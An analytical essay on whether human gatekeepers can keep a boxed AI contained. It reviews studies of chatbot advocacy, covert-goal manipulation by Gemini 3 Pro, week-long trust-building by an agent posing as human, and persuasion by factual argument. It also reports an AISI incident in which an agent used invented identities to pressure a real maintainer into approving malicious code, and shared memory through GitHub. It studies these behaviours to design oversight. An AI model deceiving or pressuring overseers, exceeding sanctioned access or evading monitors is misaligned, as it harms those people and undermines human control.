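How much this tells us depends on how many people had similar work, and no public source seems to give the number. Suppose we want to know whether 1% of testers become advocates or only 0.1%. With ten testers, the chance of at least one advocate would be 9.6% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. With 100 testers the ratio is 6.7, and with 1,000 it is 1.6. This man's advocacy is therefore fairly strong evidence for the higher rate if there were only ten testers, but almost no evidence if there were 1,000.

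His case could be reassuring if we knew he was the only advocate among many testers. With 1,000 testers, the lower rate would be more than 800 times as likely as the higher one to produce that result. But we don't know that he was the only one. He became famous because he went public, and a tester who came to the same view but kept quiet would have gone unnoticed. The right group to count may also be larger than Google's testers in 2022, since we would have heard about a similar case at any other company.

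He also differed from a gatekeeper in what he had to guard against. He was looking for discriminatory language, which doesn't prepare anyone for an appeal to their sympathy, and nothing suggests that Google had warned him about one. He did not think LaMDA was dangerous, so he had no reason to see his sympathy as a risk. His case counts against the idea that working on a model professionally makes people immune to such appeals, but it can't show how often they succeed.

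### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have put human gatekeepers in charge of a boxed language model that was trying to get out. Wachowiak and colleagues came close with one of the 14 situations they simulated in addition to their study with people. In it, a confined AI tries to convince its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access, but another language model plays the operator. They found that no single model was a good stand-in for people, and they say their simulations can't replace estimates of how susceptible humans are.

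A decisive test would have to use staff whom a laboratory had chosen, trained and warned as it would for a real box. A model should play the AI, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found models more persuasive than people. The conversations should continue for weeks. Some gatekeepers, chosen at random, would talk to a model that had not been told to get out, so that researchers could measure how often people open the box for other reasons, such as boredom or a misunderstanding. Others would work in pairs, with an adviser, or without the latest training, to show how much each precaution helps.

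The test should also include cases where release is the right decision, such as when the system has passed checks the laboratory agreed on beforehand. Otherwise a gatekeeper could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Researchers would have to register the test in advance and publish every result to avoid the main weakness of the role-play games.

A test to show that gatekeepers rarely release the AI would need to be large. If n gatekeepers all keep the box closed, we can be 95% confident only that the true release rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate of 1.5% would take about 200 gatekeepers without a single release, and ruling out 0.15% would take about 2,000, probably more people than any laboratory would train for the job. Showing that gatekeepers are unreliable would take far fewer people. If 5 gatekeepers out of 100 opened the box, the true rate would probably lie between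 2% and 11%, which is enough to conclude that one person should not be able to release the AI alone.

The hardest part of testing gatekeepers is making the danger feel real. People who sign up for an experiment know that no university would let them cause a disaster, so they may open the box out of curiosity. Putting their money at stake helps, but losing $500 is far less serious than endangering the world. A laboratory could get closer by running drills on its working gatekeepers, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The gatekeepers would know that drills took place but not when, and during a drill the release button would only record that someone had pressed it. Someone who suspected a drill might still press the button more readily, so drills would have to be rare and hard to distinguish from ordinary work. After several years of drills, the laboratory would have a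 record of how often its gatekeepers give in, which nobody has now.

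## What a system pursuing a goal could get from the same human tendencies

How often gatekeepers give in would also depend on whether the boxed system was trying to get out. Most of the chatbots in the advocacy episodes don't seem to have been trying. ChatGPT coached James through building a computer that could never have run it, and Charlotte boasted about manipulating people to the man who was hoping to rebuild it. A goal-directed system chooses what it does and says for the effect on some outcome, so it would have good reason to avoid both mistakes. Researchers have given models goals of this kind and measured how far people go along with the models. In July 2026, a model pressured a real person whose approval it needed, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

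### What a goal would add

A system trying to get out would ask for something that could release it. James spent nine weeks on his project and Jonathan Gavalas allegedly drove to an airport with knives, but nothing either man did could have released an AI. A gatekeeper might be able to release one in a few seconds by approving a settings change, and someone who would never give up nine weeks for a chatbot might still approve it. But a gatekeeper knows in advance which requests to refuse, and James did not.

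A goal also gives a system a reason to choose its target. ChatGPT gained its advocates by talking to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that one gatekeeper in a team of 20 has a 10% chance of yielding to a serious attempt, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. A system that approaches one of them at random succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and one that picks out the weakest succeeds 10% of the time. If it can try all 20, its chance is 11.7%, so picking out the weakest hardly matters. Choosing a target therefore helps most when the system is likely to get no further attempts after a failure. A laboratory that shuts down all conversations after the first reported attempt gets most of the benefit of doing so only if it also decides at random who talks to the system.

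A patient system could wait for a good moment. Charlotte, by contrast, brought up its imprisonment again as soon as blaked changed the subject, which moved him but might have alarmed someone else. Waiting also has drawbacks for the system, because it has to be useful and well behaved in the meantime, and its gatekeeper may change jobs before a good moment comes.

Patience would be of little use to a system without memory and a consistent story. When blaked restarted his conversation, Charlotte became a different character, which ended the character's effect on him. Lemoine found that LaMDA's personas varied between conversations. A system with a goal would have a reason to present the same character every time, but it would need to remember what it had said. Even if a laboratory erases the system's memory after each session, a gatekeeper who mentions yesterday's conversation restores part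 of it, and blaked had planned to restore all of Charlotte's by training a new model on his saved chats.

### Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a health product. In the investment task, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Participants recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and recorded their view again. They could then act on it, first at no cost, such as by signing a petition, and then by giving up or risking some of their payment for taking part.

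About a third of the participants read about the subject on cards slanted towards one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model this goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the other, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons the person can examine.

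Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. If replies were independent, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the first group and 37% in the second would contain a cue. So a covert goal was enough to produce some manipulation that nobody had asked for. The figures cover only public policy because the researchers had checked the judging model against human readers only on that subject.

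The extra cues often made no difference to what people believed or did. The table compares both versions of the model with the cards.

| What people did | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their existing view more strongly | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards; instructions to manipulate helped further | The version with only a goal did worse than the cards |
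| Changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the version told to manipulate beat the cards |
| Agreed to a free step, such as signing a petition | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or risked part of their payment | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

In the five results where both versions simply beat the cards, telling the model to manipulate people had no significant effect beyond that of giving it a goal. The instruction clearly helped in two others, strengthening people's views on investments and changing their minds about health products. Ordinary advocacy may therefore account for most of the effect on policy and finance. If so, a laboratory can't make a boxed system safe to talk to just by training it not to use manipulative language, because a system that argued politely for its release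 might be about as persuasive.

People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many of them. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt more often when a participant was stubborn. Still, the disparagement and doubt resemble the messages in which Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent. A gatekeeper would be sensible to report any message that criticises colleagues, even if it contains no request.

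The model changed beliefs more reliably than actions. Of the six tests of action in the table, it beat the cards in only two, and the money involved was a small bonus. It got people to invest more often but not to donate to a campaign or pay for a health product. A gatekeeper could likewise come to believe that an AI was safe and still leave the box closed. But a gatekeeper, whose job is to act on that belief, may be more likely to do so than someone who has just formed an opinion about food supplements.

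The results also varied too much between topics for one to predict another. The model did best on finance and worst on health, perhaps because its safeguards on medical topics made it repetitive, or because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from other people, were unusually convincing. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A rate from finance therefore shouldn't be applied to opening a box, which is a very different kind of decision.

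### A week of messages and one request

Five exchanges leave little time to build trust gradually. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) gave a model a week to test whether it could gain the kind of trust used in romance-baiting. In this fraud, scammers spend weeks building a friendship or romance with someone before steering them towards a fake investment.

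Volunteers from a university community agreed to text two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was in fact an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers included in the final analysis, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked.

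The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it. One said it made them feel "heard and understood". The volunteers rated the AI slightly higher for reliability too, but that difference was not statistically significant. They sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages, so the gap in compliance may partly reflect how much more they had talked to it. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary work and may have been less attentive.

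The percentages amount to ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Everyone had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If six complied only with the AI and none only with the human, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the numbers were eight and two, it would occur about 11% of the time. Ten people also left the study before the end, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say were unrelated to it.

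The two requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game, with different explanations, and some people may have had more use for the productivity app. No one received either request on the first day, so the study can't show that a week of conversation increased compliance. A fairer test would swap the apps between the partners and ask some people before any friendship had formed.

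The most important limitation for gatekeepers is that the volunteers thought they were talking to a person. Some grew suspicious, and one asked whether the partner was using AI to write, but nearly all of those with doubts accepted the partner's explanations. Gressel and colleagues also gave the agent's instructions to three commercial models and asked them directly whether they were AI. They asked each model five questions 20 times each, and the models kept pretending to be human in all 300 trials. A boxed AI couldn't win trust this way, because its gatekeeper would know it was an AI. But the trials show that instructions can easily make a model lie about itself, so a gatekeeper should not treat a boxed AI's answers about its own aims as evidence.

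Installing a harmless app is also a small favour, and Gressel and colleagues warn against treating the 46% as a forecast of financial losses. Their interviews with 145 people from the scam industry suggest that professional scammers don't assume someone who trusts them will do whatever they ask. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust. They then handed the victims over to senior specialists, because the bosses considered the request for money too important to leave to anyone else.

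In the study, three widely used filters for harmful text flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages look harmless one at a time. A filter on a boxed AI's output would probably have the same weakness. A laboratory supervisor who read a month of conversations together would be more likely to notice that a gatekeeper had begun to confide in the system.

### Whether argument is more dangerous than affection

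Research on persuasion suggests that information may matter more than affection, which the advocacy episodes make look like the main danger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran large experiments in which models tried to change people's political views. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the results, the amount of factual material in the replies mattered most, while making the model larger or tailoring its replies to the individual mattered less. Separate experiments with voters in the US, Canada and Poland also found that models persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

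These results complicate the argument from weaker to stronger systems. If size is not the main source of persuasive power, a much larger model may be only slightly better at changing minds, as Clara Collier suspected. But the tasks in these experiments may not have required much intelligence. Many people can list facts about a tax policy, but few can construct a convincing technical argument that an AI is safe, and a more capable model could do that better. Pay did not help people catch up with models in the experiments by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues.

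A reply full of facts is hard to check, and its facts needn't all be true. Suppose an AI supports its case with eight claims, two of them false, and the gatekeeper has time to check five. The chance of missing both false claims is

(3 ÷ 8) × (2 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. If it makes 40 claims, again with two false, the chance of missing both rises to

(35 ÷ 40) × (34 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.76

The gatekeeper has done the same amount of work and will probably feel better informed, because all five claims turned out to be true. A laboratory could limit how many claims the AI may make in support of a request, or refuse to act until someone has checked them all.

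I think argument is probably the greater risk for a trained gatekeeper, mainly because the job requires listening to it.

A gatekeeper can treat growing fondness for the system as a warning sign and ask for a transfer, but nobody could do the job while treating every good argument that way. Affection also tends to take longer to develop, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested.

Knowing the AI's goal is also a better defence against affection than against a flawed proof. A plea for freedom is somewhat less persuasive when it comes from a system with an obvious interest in making it. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so knowing the author does little to help a gatekeeper who can't tell a valid proof from a subtly flawed one.

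The two can also work together, because someone who likes the system may check its claims less carefully and may want the argument for release to succeed. A second signatory who has never talked to the AI would help with both problems.

### The maintainer who refused

The people in these experiments had little to guard. In July 2026, a model tried to influence someone with more to guard, the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer was a kind of gatekeeper, deciding which changes went into the software. The model was an agent in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how one agent targeted the real project.

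The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers before submitting malicious code and using invented people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

This was not an escape from a box. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. As far as anyone can tell, the agent did not want its freedom either. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that the agent believed a machine in the test network downloaded software from this project. The agent needed the maintainer's approval to finish its task.

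Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to its persistence in pursuing the task. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they saw no strategy behind what chatbots were doing to people, but this agent clearly had one, with a target, a specific request and a reason for making it. In a number of runs, the task's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed the agent towards other methods, but AISI also saw such behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

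Such behaviour was uncommon even in these conditions. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

One refusal is weak evidence of how firm gatekeepers are. The chance of a refusal would be 50% if maintainers gave in to such pressure half the time and 99% if they gave in one time in a hundred, so a refusal is only about twice as likely if maintainers are firm. A member of the public had also helped this maintainer by opening some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), warning the project that it was malicious. As with James and Brooks, the useful information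 came from outside the conversation.

The agents also worked around their lack of shared memory. One of them left public messages on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A boxed AI would have no website to write on, but a laboratory that erases the AI's memory should also check what the AI can store in files, in code it writes for the staff or in the gatekeeper's notes.

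### What the replays found

In October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic replayed the incident many times without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from an early point. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that a kind of momentum had built up.

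AISI's researchers found the model harder to discourage. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic had put the concern into the model's own reasoning, and a concern placed there could affect the model's next step more than a fact it had to notice for itself.

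Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI cautions that these models also described the situation as a test more often, so they may have been better behaved or only more suspicious of a test. The same doubt would apply to a boxed AI that behaved well during a trial period.

A laboratory can't establish that a system would respect its gatekeeper by asking it whether deceiving the gatekeeper would be wrong, since Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway. If a system is much easier to stop early than late, the gatekeeper should report its first improper request instead of waiting to see whether it drops the request.

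The incident also changes what a gatekeeper should expect to hear. Lemoine and blaked talked to a character who spoke of fear and captivity. A system that needs wider access to finish a difficult job may never mention freedom, and its request might look like routine work, similar to the coding assistant's in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. A gatekeeper trained only on stories like Charlotte's could approve such a request without realising that it had anything to do with the box.

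### When the gatekeeper knows what the AI wants

Unlike most of the people in these studies, a gatekeeper would know both that the speaker was an AI and that it might have the goal of being released. The people who talked to Gemini 3 Pro knew it was an AI but not that it had a covert goal. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' study knew neither, and the software maintainer dealt with accounts that posed as human.

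The findings about factual argument probably carry over best to a boxed AI, since neither a label nor knowing which side the model was on clearly helped people resist in the experiments on warnings. The 46% compliance after a week of friendship carries over much less well, because it depended on a false belief about who the friend was. Some of the effect might remain, since James and blaked became attached to something they knew was a machine. What the maintainer incident showed about the system's persistence doesn't depend on what the gatekeeper knows.

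A gatekeeper can know that an AI is trying to get out without knowing which of its requests would help it do so. A gatekeeper who would refuse to open the box might still grant ten small permissions that together amount to opening it. Someone else should keep a list of everything the system has been given and consider each new request together with everything on that list.

An experiment could measure how much knowing the model's goal protects people. Researchers would give every participant the same permission to guard and the same reasons for guarding it, and tell a randomly chosen half that the model's goal was to obtain it. The model would only present arguments to some participants and only make conversation with others, and it would ask for the permission either on the first day or after a month. If participants who knew the goal refused equally often at both times, a model's ability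 to wait would look much less dangerous. If they refused less often after a month, a laboratory would have a reason to rotate its gatekeepers and some idea of how soon to do it.

The experiment could be fairly small if the effect is large. About 45 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in compliance from 46% to 18%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 in each group, and a laboratory would hope to see rates that low among its own staff.
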